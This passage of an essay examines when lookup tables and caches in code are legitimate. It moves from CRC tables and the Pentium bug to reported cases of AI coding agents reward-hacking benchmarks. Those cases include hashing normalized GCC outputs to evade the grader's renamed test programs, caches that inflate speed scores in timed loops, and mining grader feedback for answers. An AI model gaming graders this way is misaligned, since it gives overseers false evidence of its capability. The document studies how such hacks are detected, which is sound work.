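One way to judge a suspicious line is to delete it and see which answers change. Deleting `if n == 0: return 0` from the Fibonacci function makes it fail for every n from 2 upwards, because all of those calls eventually reach 0. Deleting the line about 9 from `is_prime` changes only the answer for 9. This test isn't conclusive, because a sound prime-number function may contain `if n < 2: return False`, and deleting that line might also affect only a few small inputs. But that line follows from the definition of a prime number, which excludes numbers below 2 and doesn't single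 out 9 or 15.

### Honest values under keys taken from the tests

The values in a table can be legitimate even when the choice of keys isn't. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes another compiler task, in which the agents could see the test programs and run GCC. The designers expected agents to build tables of answers, so to catch this they graded each compiler again on copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing.

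One agent got around this by ignoring those differences. It ran GCC on the test programs and stored the results. To make each key, it stripped out spacing and comments, replaced every name with a placeholder, and hashed what was left. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest solution scored 289. The keys may have been unsafe, because if the agent used the same placeholder for every name, `a - b` and `b - a` would get the same key.

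The designers then tried changes that affect more than names, such as adding redundant parentheses or writing constants in a different form. The share of programs missing from the table rose from 0% to 98.6%. The programs still behaved the same, so a real compiler should have handled them equally well.

This table fails the origin test because GCC isn't the agent's compiler. But suppose the agent had written its own compiler and used it to fill the table. Every value would then pass on both readings. With the table emptied, the agent's compiler would produce the same results more slowly. If the grader scored only correctness, the table would be harmless, since the compiler would earn the same score without it. If the grader also scored speed, the agent would get credit for near-instant results that users would never get on programs outside the test set.

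Choosing keys in advance can be legitimate. An online shop may compute the prices of its hundred most popular products every morning so that those pages load quickly. Customers ask for these products most often, so the choice speeds up the shop's actual work. Graded inputs are different because the grader uses them as a sample to estimate how the program does on untested inputs. Choosing keys to match the sample makes that estimate wrong.

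The origin test could cover this if "contents" included the keys. It would then require that the keys also come from the program's ordinary operation, or at least from something other than the tests. That rule would be harder to apply, because a reviewer can check a value by recomputing it but has no similar way to check why a programmer chose a key.

### What emptying the table does to speed

Emptying a table does change the program's speed, as conceded in the second step of the argument, and this matters a great deal when speed is part of the score. The palindrome checker from the first section gives the same answers with or without its cache, so its correctness results are sound. But its speed score came from the cache, and the argument gives no reason to trust that score.

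Sometimes the correctness tests don't run the shortcut at all. *PerfAgent* describes an agent that sped up NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, by caching the result of the timed task. The program used the cache only for very large inputs, like those in the timed task. The correctness tests used smaller inputs, so they never checked the code path being timed.

Speed can also decide whether an answer counts as correct. By the formula in the first section, the slow recursive Fibonacci function needs 40,730,022,147 calls to compute fib(50), which takes about 68 minutes at 10 million calls per second. An agent could run it once, save the result, and submit the slow function together with that one entry. If a test calls fib(50) with a ten-second limit, the program passes. The function produced the entry and would produce it again, but with the table emptied, the program would run out of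 time and fail.

So the claim that a table changes speed and not answers holds only if the program has no time limit. Under a time limit, a table can make a general path that is far too slow look adequate, even though that path computed every value in the table. This happens only on inputs in the table, which is another reason to ask how someone chose the keys.

### The conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses a lookup table to hold a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so a large team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible and stores the list in the machine. Each time the person types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types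 its next line.

The machine gives a sensible reply to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

Most hardcoded tables fail when someone tries an input that isn't in them. Block's machine covers every input within its hour, as does `fib_dict` if the exercise limited n to values from 0 to 30. Emptying the table would leave either one with no answers, but no permitted test could expose this dependence. Block therefore objects only to how the machine produces its replies, and concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on its causes.

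Block considers the objection that programmers are responsible for what any machine does. He replies that if designers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own. But if the conversation machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. The same distinction applies to the Fibonacci programs. The programmer who wrote `memo_fib` did not need to know that fib(30) is 832,040.

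In another of Block's examples, which involves no table, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does well against both by copying each one's moves against the other. A "compiler" that passes every program to GCC would do much the same. Both can respond to new situations, which a table of stored answers can't do, but their results are not evidence that Jones is good at chess or that the program can compile code itself.

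In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) discusses a similar machine in a debate about consciousness. It is a giant lookup table (GLUT) that contains a response to everything a human brain could sense. Such tables grow very quickly. A table of the products of any two numbers from 1 to 100 needs 10,000 entries. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives a figure of 7.6 × 10^585 entries for a table of all conversations with twenty remarks of ten words each, using a vocabulary of 850 words.

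Philosophers usually suppose that the table exists. Yudkowsky objects that a table with such improbable contents needs an explanation. The obvious explanation is that someone ran a computer model of a brain on every possible input and saved the outputs. In that case, the table produces remarks about consciousness because a conscious process produced its entries. Yudkowsky compares the table to a cellphone, which can also produce such remarks because there is a person at the other end.

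Yudkowsky argues that if someone made tables at random and picked out one that happened to behave like a person, the source would be whatever did the picking. The same reasoning applies to code that an agent can submit more than once. Suppose a task has twenty tests with yes-or-no answers, and the grader reports which ones failed. The agent submits a table that answers "yes" to everything, changes the entries that failed, and resubmits it, passing all twenty tests. The agent never saw an expected answer and could truthfully say that it guessed every entry, but the answers still came from the grader, which selected them.

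Both thought experiments support the idea that credit for an answer belongs to whatever worked it out, but they don't settle when it is acceptable to use a program whose answers were worked out elsewhere. A cellphone is no worse for relaying answers that someone else worked out. Similarly, `fib_dict` gives the right answer every time to someone who needs Fibonacci numbers up to 30, though it doesn't show whether a model can write a Fibonacci algorithm.

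Yudkowsky's main example is also hard to classify under the origin test. A completely general computation produced every entry, but that computation isn't part of the machine, and the machine couldn't respond if its table were emptied. Programmers often build much smaller tables this way. One program computes the entries, and the program people use contains only the results.

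## Tables computed before the program runs

The entries of a static table exist before the program starts, so they can't have come from the program's own general path. Programmers still use such tables in compression software, processors and chess programs. If those tables are sound, a shortcut can fail the origin test and still be legitimate, and people must have some other reason to trust its entries.

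### A checksum table worked out by hand

ZIP files and PNG images contain checksums, which are short numbers computed from the data that let a program detect damage. Both formats use one called CRC-32. To compute it a byte at a time, a program needs a 32-bit number for each of the 256 possible bytes. This loop finds the number for byte n:

```python
def crc_entry(n):
    for _ in range(8):
        if n & 1:                          # the last binary digit is 1
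            n = (n >> 1) ^ 0xEDB88320
        else:
            n = n >> 1
    return n

table = [crc_entry(n) for n in range(256)]
```

The operation `n >> 1` drops the last binary digit of `n`, and `^` means exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 in each binary digit where two numbers differ. The loop is a form of long division. It treats the byte as a polynomial with coefficients 0 or 1, multiplies it by x^32, and finds the remainder after dividing by a fixed polynomial, which the constant EDB88320 encodes in hexadecimal.

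For n = 1, the eight steps are short enough to do by hand:

| Step | Last binary digit | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Shift, then XOR | EDB88320 |
| 2 | 0 | Shift | 76DC4190 |
| 3 | 0 | Shift | 3B6E20C8 |
| 4 | 0 | Shift | 1DB71064 |
| 5 | 0 | Shift | 0EDB8832 |
| 6 | 0 | Shift | 076DC419 |
| 7 | 1 | Shift, then XOR | EE0E612C |
| 8 | 0 | Shift | 77073096 |

The result matches the entry for 1 printed by Adler (1996), in *crc32.c*, a source file from the zlib compression library.

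The same eight steps give seven other entries. If n is 2, the first step turns it into 1, and the other seven steps repeat the first seven rows above, so the entry for 2 is EE0E612C. The entries for 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 are the results in rows 6 down to 1. The Linux kernel's *gen crc32table* fills in the rest using the rule that the entry for i XOR j is the XOR of the entries for i and j. For example, 3 is 1 XOR 2, and 77073096 XOR EE0E612C is 990951BA, which is the entry for 3 in Adler's table.

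A program then uses the table like this:

```python
def crc32(data):
    crc = 0xFFFFFFFF
    for byte in data:
        crc = table[(crc ^ byte) & 0xFF] ^ (crc >> 8)
    return crc ^ 0xFFFFFFFF
```

Each lookup replaces eight trips around the loop. Calling `crc_entry` there instead would give the same checksum more slowly.

Adler's file contains both the loop and the 256 printed numbers, and a compiler setting determines which the program uses. If the setting is on, the program fills the table when it first needs it. By default it is off, and the compiler leaves out the loop, so the program contains only the numbers. If someone replaced those numbers with zeros, every file of four or more bytes would get the checksum FFFFFFFF. The source file therefore passes the origin test, but the program most people would compile from it fails. Both versions produce identical checksums, and it is hard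 to see why anyone should object to the default.

### Ways of filling the same table

The sample code in the *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification, Version 1.2* computes the CRC table while the program is running and sets a flag when it has finished. The entries have the same support as those in a memo table, because the program's own code has just computed them. But if several parts of the program run at once, one might read an entry before another has written it. Adler notes in a later version of his file, *crc32.c* (2022), that nothing protects the table while the program is filling it, and he tells programmers to fill it before they allow more than one part to use it.

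The compiler can also compute the table when it builds the program. Apache Avro's documentation includes the source of a Rust version of bzip2, a compression program, in which the compiler runs a function called `generate_crc32_table` and puts the results into the finished program. A check beside it stops the build if the polynomial is wrong. Because every build computes the table again, a change to the function can't leave old entries behind. But a user who has only the finished program has to trust that this source code produced the table's 256 numbers.

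Another method is to run the generator separately and copy its output into the source code. Apple publishes a small program from gzip that prints the 256 numbers in C format. Adler's 2022 file can also be turned into a program that writes out the table. As long as the generator is still available, anyone can run it again and compare its output with the table. But this check is optional, so someone could change the generator and forget to update the table. Even if the output matches the table, the generator itself may be wrong.

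### The Pentium's missing entries

That last problem probably explains one of the best-known faults in computing history. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, used a table of 2,048 entries to divide numbers. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) describes the method, which resembles long division. At each step the processor takes the leading digits of the divisor and of the current remainder and looks up the next digit of the answer. Digits can be negative, so a later digit can correct one that was slightly too high. In decimal, if the answer is 29 and the first digit chosen is 3, the next can be −1, because 30 − 1 is 29. But some entries that should have held 2 held 0 by mistake, and later digits can't correct an error that large.

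In 1994 a number theorist, Professor Nicely, found that three Pentium computers gave a wrong answer for 1/824633702441. Intel said it had computed the chip's lookup table correctly, but a script that copied the table into the chip left out a few entries. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, an article from December 1994, gives the number of missing entries as five.

*Intel's $475 million error* disputes both the number of missing entries and the cause. It reports 16, based on a table worked out from the pattern of transistors seen under a microscope. The missing entries lie along the upper edge of the region where the digit must be 2. To save time, the processor adds only the leading digits of the remainder before each lookup, so the lookup can land one row too low. To allow for this, the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by one row, but they apparently also lowered the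 upper edge, which should have stayed where it was.

The number of missing entries fits this explanation. The table uses four binary digits of the divisor, so it has 16 columns, and lowering an edge by one row removes one entry from each column. A copying error would be unlikely to leave such a regular gap. Of the 16 missing entries, only five can come up in an actual division, so only those five caused errors. Intel's statement may still be technically true if the script it referred to was the program that generated the table.

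The origin test would catch the error under only one of the two explanations. If the script dropped entries while copying, a comparison with the generator's output would have revealed the gaps, but if the generator used the wrong edge, it would produce the same 16 zeros every time and the comparison would show no difference. The Pentium had a circuit that checked the table by computing a checksum over all its entries. The check confirmed that the chip held the intended values, but, as the article explains, "the intended values were wrong."

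Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the fault, which affected about one in 9 billion random divisions. Intel fixed it by putting 2 in all the unused entries, which removed the edge. The new table was also simpler and needed 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112. Replacing the faulty chips cost Intel $475 million.

### Checking a table without its generator

Sometimes nobody is sure where a table came from. The CRC table in the original bzip2 code had the comment "vaguely derived from code by Rob Warnock." The programmers of the Rust version could write a new generator for the table because the CRC is simple and well documented.

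Without a generator, a reviewer can look for patterns that the entries should follow. The XOR rule catches almost any typing error in a CRC table, because a wrong entry breaks the rule. But it can't show that the table is for the right polynomial, because a table for any other polynomial also follows the rule, as does a table of 256 zeros. To rule those out, the reviewer needs outside information, such as the published CRC-32 checksum of the text "123456789", which is CBF43926. Computing that checksum uses at most nine of the entries, but the XOR rule can check that the rest are consistent with them.

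Chess programs use much larger tables that few people could recompute. An *endgame table* covers every position with a given set of pieces. For each position, it records who wins with perfect play and often how many moves the win takes. A program builds the table backwards, starting from all the positions in which Black is checkmated. It then finds those in which White can give checkmate at once, then those in which every Black move leads to one of these, and so on. When it can find no more wins for either side, the remaining positions are draws.

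For king and queen against king, symmetry leaves at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 positions with each side to move, and White needs at most ten moves to win. If White has about 25 moves to choose from each time and Black about 4, there are about 2.5 × 10^19 ways to play ten White moves and the nine Black replies between them. A program that searched forwards through 10 million of these sequences per second would need about 80,000 years. Nearly all of them pass through the same few thousand positions, so a table with one byte per position can replace the search and takes up less than 75 kilobytes.

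Chess endgame tables for seven pieces cover about 424 trillion positions. In 2012 a team in Moscow used a supercomputer to build a set that took up 140 terabytes. A set from 2018, which records less information, takes up 18.4 terabytes.

A user can check a chess endgame table using only the rules of chess, without trusting the people who built it. Suppose the table gives the number of moves to checkmate for each won or lost position. If the winning side is to move, it must have a move to a position with the next lower number, and no move that wins faster. If the losing side is to move, all its moves must lead to wins for the opponent, and the best of them must delay checkmate for as long as the table gives. In a position marked as a draw, the player to move must have no winning move and, unless it is stalemate, at least one move that keeps the draw. A table that passes these checks at every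 position is correct. The proof is by induction on the distance from checkmate, starting with checkmate itself, which is easy to recognize.

This proof needs the numbers. In king against king neither side can ever give checkmate, so every position is a draw. A table without numbers could mark every position with White to move as a White win, and every position with Black to move as a Black loss. Each White move would then lead to a Black loss and each Black move to a White win, so the table would be consistent even though every entry was wrong. Numbers rule out such a table because they must count down to zero at a checkmate, which can't occur here.

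Real endgame tables have contained errors. *Space-Efficient Indexing of Chess Endgame Table* cites a 1989 article called "A Correction to Some KRKB-Database Results", about king and rook against king and bishop. A correct table can also mislead if it leaves out information that affects the result. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A table keyed only on the positions of the pieces doesn't account for how many of those moves have already been made, so it may list a win that the player can't complete before the opponent can claim a draw.

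Programmers traditionally filled a chess program's *opening book*, which supplies its first moves, with moves from games between strong players. Masters played these moves and often won, but nobody has computed that they are best, and the program's own search might well prefer others. The book still benefits a person who wants a strong opponent. In a contest between programs, though, it can make it hard to tell which one searches better, so organizers often require all the programs to start from the same set of opening positions.

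### Standards, measurements and memory

Some tables hold entries that no general procedure could compute. Since 1972 an international body has occasionally added a *leap second* to official time to keep it close to the Earth's irregular rotation. Software that converts between official time and atomic time needs a table of the dates. No program can compute the dates of future leap seconds, because they depend on measurements not yet made. The table's authority comes from the measurements and the official announcements. Its entries for past dates stay correct, but the table becomes incomplete when the body announces another leap second.

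A standard can go further and make a table correct by definition. DES, an encryption method that the US government adopted in 1977, includes eight tables of 64 numbers each. Programmers had to copy them from the standard, because a program with different numbers would not have been using DES. The only possible mistakes were therefore in the copying, though a correct copy doesn't show that the numbers were a good choice.

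Both tables would fail the origin test, yet no one could write these programs without them, which seems enough to show that passing the test isn't necessary. Even if the test applies only when a general path could exist, the default version of zlib is still a counterexample.

Tables that a language model writes from memory are harder to judge. The table in `fib_dict` was written this way, and its 31 numbers are correct. Fibonacci numbers and CRC tables appear in so many documents that a model can probably reproduce them. There is less reason to trust a less common table, because wrong numbers look the same as correct ones. Long tables are risky even if the model rarely makes mistakes. If each of the 256 entries in a CRC table had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the table would still have about a 23% chance of containing at least one error.

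These doubts are about whether the entries are correct, and a reviewer can often settle them with little work. For `fib_dict`, a reviewer can use 29 additions to check that every number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it.

A table copied from the tests' expected outputs has the weakest support. Its entries are only as reliable as the tests and cover only the inputs that the tests cover. If a test contains a wrong answer, the table repeats it and passes, while a correct program fails. Passing the tests is also no evidence that the copied entries are correct, since they would match even if all of them were wrong. Agreement is reassuring when someone computes the table separately, because the same mistake is unlikely to occur in both the table and the tests.

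### Precomputed answers in programming contests

A programming contestant may run a slow program at home for an hour and paste its results into the program they submit. The submitted code could not have computed those answers within the time limit. Many contest solutions rely on this technique, as did the slow Fibonacci function in the previous section, which passed a timed test with one saved answer. Contestants generally regard it as fair because finding a table small enough to submit can take some skill.

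In programming contests, the main limit on precomputed tables is the allowed length of the source code. On Codeforces, a popular contest site, it is 64 kilobytes. Consider a problem that asks how many prime numbers there are up to n, for any n up to one billion. Storing all billion answers would take several gigabytes. A contestant could instead store just the counts at each multiple of one million. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion, so none of the thousand entries needs more than eight digits, and with commas the table takes at most 9,000 characters. To answer for n = 123,456,789, the program looks up the count for 123 million and then tests only the next 456,789 numbers.

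Because of the length limit, this program must include a working method for finding primes. The table lets it skip most of the counting, but the program could answer without the table given enough time.

A length limit does little when the complete list is short. The 31 numbers in `fib_dict` have 103 digits in total, which is about as long as a simple function that computes them.

### A table that covers every allowed input

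The dictionary `fib_dict` covers every input that the Fibonacci exercise on LeetCode allows, so no valid test can distinguish it from a function that works for any n. LeetCode probably limited n to 30 so that the plain recursive function would finish in time.

Programmers don't object that zlib looks up numbers in its CRC table instead of calculating them, so lookup alone doesn't explain what is wrong with `fib_dict`, even though the exercise is to "calculate F(n)". Both tables cover every input they can receive, but zlib uses its 256 entries as one step in a method that works on files of any length. The Pentium likewise used its 2,048 entries to divide any two numbers. In `fib_dict` the table is the whole solution, so once someone has typed in the answers, the program has nothing left to do.

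The main practical objection to this design is that the dictionary has a fixed set of entries. If the limit rose to 40, the recursive function would still work, though slowly, but the dictionary would need ten more entries.

Another objection is about understanding. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino discuss John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. They argue that the thought experiment is irrelevant to Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, but that an equivalent argument applies to a test limited to a chess endgame. They use Donald Michie's term "human window" for methods that need no more memory or calculation than a person can manage. A complete endgame table lies outside the window because it needs an enormous memory and almost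 no calculation. Some of its wins take more than five hundred moves, and a player who looks one up gets the right move with no explanation of why it is right.

The missing reason matters to a teacher or grader, but blaming the dictionary for that seems odd. The exercise required 31 answers, and a grader who wants evidence of a method could ask about more values of n than a solver could list.

### Stored builds

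Most people who install software also rely on a stored result. A compiler turns the developers' source code into a program, and users download that program instead of compiling it themselves. They want to know that the download matches what they would get by compiling the source code.

Nix, which builds and installs software, reuses finished packages much as a memo table reuses stored answers. Before it builds a package, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from everything the build declares as an input, including the source code, the compiler, the settings and the other packages it needs. This hash is the key. If a *binary cache*, a server that stores finished packages, has an entry for that key, Nix can download the package instead of building it. If the developers change one line of the source code, the key changes and the old entry no longer matches.

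The server signs each entry with a secret key, and Nix normally refuses entries without a signature the user has chosen to trust. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved this file for these inputs and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is the true result of the build. If an attacker took over the machine that builds the packages, the server would sign whatever that machine produced.

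*Reproducible builds* address this problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. A suspicious user can then repeat the build and compare the files, and Nix has a command for this. People can also compare results from machines that belong to different organizations, which makes it much harder for one attacker to go unnoticed.

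Many builds fail this test at first because of hidden inputs. A compiler may write the current time into the program, or another machine may read the files in a different order. Nix blocks some of these inputs by hiding the network and undeclared files from the build, and developers commonly replace the current time with a fixed date. Until they have removed all these differences, they can't tell from a mismatch whether someone tampered with the file or it was built at a different time.

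Even a perfect match between builders' files doesn't show that the files are correct, and the Pentium's checking circuit had the same limitation. If the source code contains a bug, every honest builder will reproduce it exactly. If they all use the same tampered compiler, their identical files will all contain the attacker's changes.

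## Caches that are filled honestly and still inflate a speed score

A program can compute every answer in its cache correctly and still mislead a grader who measures its speed. Suppose a function takes one second, and the grader calls it 100 times with the same input and averages the times. With a cache, the first call takes one second and the other 99 take almost no time, so the average is about 0.01 seconds. The function appears 100 times faster, although computing the answer still takes one second.

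The size of this speedup depends on how many calls the grader's loop makes. With 1,000 calls the program would appear 1,000 times faster, and with a single call it wouldn't appear faster at all. A better algorithm that halved the time of every call would give a speedup of 2 in both cases, and would rank far below the cache in a test of 100 calls.

The cache passes the origin test on both the historical and the reproducibility readings, because the general path computed the cache's one entry and would compute the same entry now. Emptying the cache wouldn't change any answers. The palindrome checker in the first section got its speed score this way, and AI agents have since used the same method on some of the most widely used Python libraries.

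### Fourteen caches from one experiment

The most detailed account is in *PerfAgent*, a July 2026 paper by Ryan Deng and colleagues. They tested agents on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a set of 100 tasks from the SWE-fficiency benchmark. In each task, the agent receives the source code of a Python library and a short, slow script that uses it. The agent has to edit the library so that the script runs faster and the library's own tests still pass. They counted a task as solved if the agent's changes achieved at least 95% of a human expert's speedup.

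One of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a simple loop. It could submit up to five versions of its changes, and after each one the system reported the running time and prompted it to continue. It solved 62% of the tasks. A hack detector, which included a language model judge, then flagged 18 of its successful solutions, and removing them lowered the score to 44%. Fourteen of the 18 cached results or kept other state between calls.

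The script the agent was trying to speed up ran the same work many times in a loop. Deng and colleagues replaced it with one that timed only the first run, and repeated the experiment. The number of flagged solutions fell from 18 to 3. The agent now scored 49% before hacks were removed and 46% after.

The scores after removal, 44% and 46%, are too close to tell apart, since each comes from a single run. But the change in timing lowered the agent's original score by 13 points, apparently without reducing its honest successes.

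Two other agents that used GPT-5.1 on the same tasks had almost no flagged successes. The detector lowered OpenHands's score from 27% to 26% and left Codex's at 39%. Neither agent had the five rounds of timing reports, so pressure to keep lowering a measured time may have made caching more likely, though the agents also differed in other ways.

First-run timing doesn't always work so well. The full PerfAgent system uses it too, and its score with the open model Kimi-K2 fell from 46% to 32% when hacks were removed. The paper doesn't report how many of those hacks were caches.

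Deng and colleagues describe each of the GPT-5.1 agent's caches. Most were in pandas, a library for tables of data. One task repeatedly called `dropna`, which removes rows with missing values, on the same table. The agent stored the shortened table inside the original, so every later call returned it without looking for missing values. Another task repeatedly formatted the same six tables, and the agent saved the output.

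In NumPy, the agent added a global cache to `legval`, a function that evaluates a sum of Legendre polynomials. The timed loop called the function on the same sum every time, so only the first call required any calculation. Two of the SciPy caches involved sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros and can be stored in several compact formats. The agent saved the result of each conversion between formats, and the script then requested the same conversions again.

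The agent also gained from the script without caching a result. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, the task was to speed up a method that rotates a shape by updating a small matrix. The agent's version only recorded the angle and postponed the update until another method needed the matrix. Postponing work like this is a respectable technique, but the script never used the matrix, so the update never ran. Anyone who then drew the shape would still have to wait for the update.

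### A fresh process for every repetition

SWE-fficiency anticipated caching between runs. Its scripts use Python's `timeit.repeat`, where `number` sets how many calls go into each timing and `repeat` sets how many timings to make. In an ordinary script, all the timings run in one process, meaning one running copy of the program with its own memory, so a cache filled during the first timing is still there for the rest.

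*SWE-fficiency* explains that the benchmark rewrites each script before grading so that it starts a new process for every timing. The cache disappears when its process ends, so the next process starts without it.

This separates the timings from each other but not the calls within a timing. In one pandas task, `number` is 5 and `repeat` is 1,000, so the grader starts 1,000 processes and makes five calls in each. A cache misses on the first call and hits on the other four, which can make the function look almost five times faster. In a NumPy task, `number` is 100, so a cache can exaggerate the speed nearly a hundredfold, as in the one-second example. Even if `number` is 1, the timed function may itself repeat a call in a loop.

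Running one call per process would close most of these gaps, but it isn't always practical. The NumPy task combines three arrays of at most 50 numbers each, so quickly that a single call would be hard to measure. Its script makes 10,000 timings of 100 calls each, so the grader would need a million processes. First calls also include one-time work. Some libraries compile a function when a program first uses it, so timing that call would mostly measure compilation.

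The agents work with the original script, because the benchmark creates the isolated version only for grading. In one SciPy task, the script fits a statistical distribution to the same 100,000 numbers 200 times and averages only the last 100 timings. If an agent added a cache, its only miss in a single process would occur during the first 100 fits, whose timings the script discards. The average would then include only lookups, and the agent might reasonably conclude that it had found an enormous improvement.

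Human programmers measure speed the same way. *SWE-fficiency* keeps the original loops partly because the people who proposed these library improvements demonstrated them with `timeit`. If one of their changes was a cache, their figures may be exaggerated in the same way.

### A judge that votes

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 102 tasks from ten code projects. The agent sees one performance test, but the final timing also uses tests with different inputs that the agent hasn't seen. As in Deng and colleagues' experiment, the agent must reach 95% of the expert's speedup. The hidden tests expose many shortcuts that work for only one kind of input, but agents still found other shortcuts.

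In November 2025, Shetty and Jain introduced a detector for reward hacks in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*. For each solution, the system collects the tests, the agent's changes, the expert's changes and a short set of criteria for telling improvements from hacks. It gives all this to GPT-5 several times and takes a majority vote. Four votes for "hack" out of five, for example, would give a verdict of "hack" with a confidence of 0.8. Shetty and Jain adjusted the criteria after checking hundreds of the detected hacks by hand.

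On average, the detector flagged 30% of the agents' attempts as hacks. Some of these had already failed the correctness tests, but 18% of all attempts passed the tests and were flagged. Most of those weren't fast enough to count as solved. Shetty and Jain report that hacks that also met the 95% requirement made up only 1–5% of all attempts, but penalizing them moved OpenAI's o3 model from second place to sixth. In the later *PerfAgent* experiments, removing hacks lowered the full system's score on GSO from 44.1% to 39.2%, a loss of five tasks.

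These figures cover every kind of hack, including deleted features and changes to the test environment, so they don't show how common caching is. The GSO leaderboard does list memoization as an example of "deceptive optimizations".

Voting makes the verdicts more consistent, but it can't correct a fault in the criteria. If every memo table counts as a hack under the criteria, all five votes will agree. Shetty and Jain describe their criteria without printing them, and acknowledge that what counts as reward hacking can be "surprisingly ambiguous."

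One of their own examples shows the difficulty. The task was to speed up NumPy's `exp`, which raises e to a given power, for 16-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 different 16-bit patterns. GPT-5 wrote a version that runs NumPy's existing `exp` on all of them at higher precision, rounds the results and stores them in a table. It then answers every 16-bit request by lookup.

The table passes the origin test because NumPy's own general path computes every entry. Its keys don't come from the tests either, because it covers every possible input of that type. It takes up 128 kilobytes, and the program fills it when it is first needed, as one version of zlib does with its CRC table. Unlike the `dropna` cache, it also speeds up calls with numbers the program has never received before.

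The detector still labeled the table a hack, and Shetty and Jain call it a "cheat sheet". Their better objection is to how GPT-5 installed it. GPT-5 replaced the public `np.exp` with an ordinary Python function that lacks some of the original's features, which other programs may depend on. The expert had instead added faster code for 16-bit numbers inside NumPy. GPT-5's solution was poor engineering, but a maintainer could have put the same table inside the existing function, and that does not seem deceptive.

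### Caches that experts add

Experts also speed up libraries by storing results. To show the variety of expert changes in its benchmark, the SWE-fficiency team had a language model sort them into categories and checked 50 of its decisions. One category, "Caching & Reuse", covers memoization and other ways to avoid repeating expensive calls. It probably leaves out some caches, because a change that introduced a new algorithm and added a cache to support it was supposed to go under algorithms.

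NumPy's Fourier transform used such a cache for many years. The transform breaks a signal down into frequencies, using trigonometric constants that depend only on the signal's length. NumPy calculated these constants for the first signal of a given length and kept them for later ones. Programs often transform thousands of different signals of the same length, and all but the first benefited.

Maintainers also accept changes that help only some users. *SWE-fficiency* cites one that made NumPy faster for small arrays and slower for large ones, and another that slowed pandas slightly on short tables to fix a problem with long ones. The maintainers merged both because the faster cases mattered more in practice. Someone who reports a slow script wants that script to run faster, so an engineer who adds a cache because it repeats work has solved the problem.

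The instructions in SWE-fficiency support this view. They tell the agent to make the given function run faster "AS IS" by editing only the library. If the function repeats a calculation, storing the result is a natural response. The PerfAgent prompt is less permissive. It tells the agent not to optimize too much for the specific inputs in the script, and to make general improvements "for the usage scenario shown." But that scenario includes the repetition, so even this prompt leaves room for a cache.

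The Matplotlib task shows how differently people can treat similar solutions. Here is how Claude 3.7 Sonnet approached it, in simplified form:

```python
if theta == self._last_theta:
    rotation = self._last_rotation
else:
    rotation = make_rotation(theta)
    self._last_theta = theta
    self._last_rotation = rotation
```

The program reuses the previous rotation matrix if the angle is the same as last time. The cache holds only one entry, and its key contains everything the matrix depends on. The cache made the script 2.4 times faster, compared with 1.9 times for the expert's version, so the cached version scored higher than the expert's on SWE-fficiency.

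The expert had replaced slow operations on a whole matrix with direct arithmetic on its entries, which speeds up every rotation. Claude's version helps only when consecutive angles are equal. For a user who rotates shapes by a different angle each time, it just adds a comparison. *SWE-fficiency* compares the two versions side by side and doesn't call Claude's a hack, while Deng and colleagues' detector flagged GPT-5.1's postponed rotation in the same task.

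### Repeated calls, memory and outdated results

The most obvious difference between a useful cache and a misleading one is how often real programs repeat a call. If a lookup takes no time and a share p of calls repeat an earlier input, the cache reduces the average time to 1 − p of what it was. The speedup is therefore 1/(1 − p):

| Share of calls that repeat an earlier input | Speedup from the cache |
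|---|---|
| 99% | 100 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 0% | 1 |

A timing loop of 100 identical calls corresponds to the first row. An algorithm that halves the time of every call gives a speedup of 2 in every row, so it beats the cache unless at least half of the calls in real use are repeats. In the last row, the cache makes the program slightly slower because lookups take some time.

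By this measure, the `dropna` cache looks weak. A programmer who needs the shortened table twice would normally save it in a variable instead of calling the function again. Some of the other flagged caches are easier to defend. One stored the result of combining two sets of row labels in pandas. Pandas combines labels automatically when a program adds two columns whose rows don't match, so a program that does a lot of arithmetic on the same pair of columns might repeat the same combination many times. The sparse-matrix caches could also help if a program keeps passing one matrix to functions that each convert it.

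Caching also uses more memory. If a table takes up one gigabyte and few of its rows have missing values, storing the result of `dropna` inside it takes up nearly another gigabyte for as long as the table exists. Speed benchmarks mostly ignore memory use, and Shetty and colleagues list it, along with ease of maintenance, among the things that GSO doesn't measure. Experts sometimes overlook it too. NumPy's store of Fourier constants could grow without limit until the developers capped its size.

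A cache can also return outdated results. Pandas stores whether a table's row labels are unique, which is safe because a program can't modify a set of labels after creating it. But a program can modify a table at any time, and unless every operation that does so also clears the stored `dropna` result, a later call will return rows from before the change. *PerfAgent* doesn't report whether the agent handled this. The changes passed the library's tests, but those tests were written before the cache existed and may not check what happens when a program calls `dropna`, modifies the table and calls it again.

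Human maintainers have had the same trouble. For years pandas cached the columns that a program had already taken out of a table, and its developers needed code in many places to clear or update the cache. OpenHands (2026), which develops one of the agents tested, says in a blog post about SWE-fficiency that the caches agents add are brittle and make code harder to maintain. That is a fair description of some of them, but it is a complaint about quality that would apply equally to a brittle cache written by a person.

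These differences are matters of degree, and a judge who sees only the code and the tests has little evidence about the most important one. The GSO detector also compares each solution with the expert's, so a cache could look suspicious if the expert rewrote the algorithm but ordinary if the expert also used a cache, even if both caches would help users equally. Deng and colleagues reviewed every flagged solution by hand, but still warn that such a judge may flag legitimate shortcuts.

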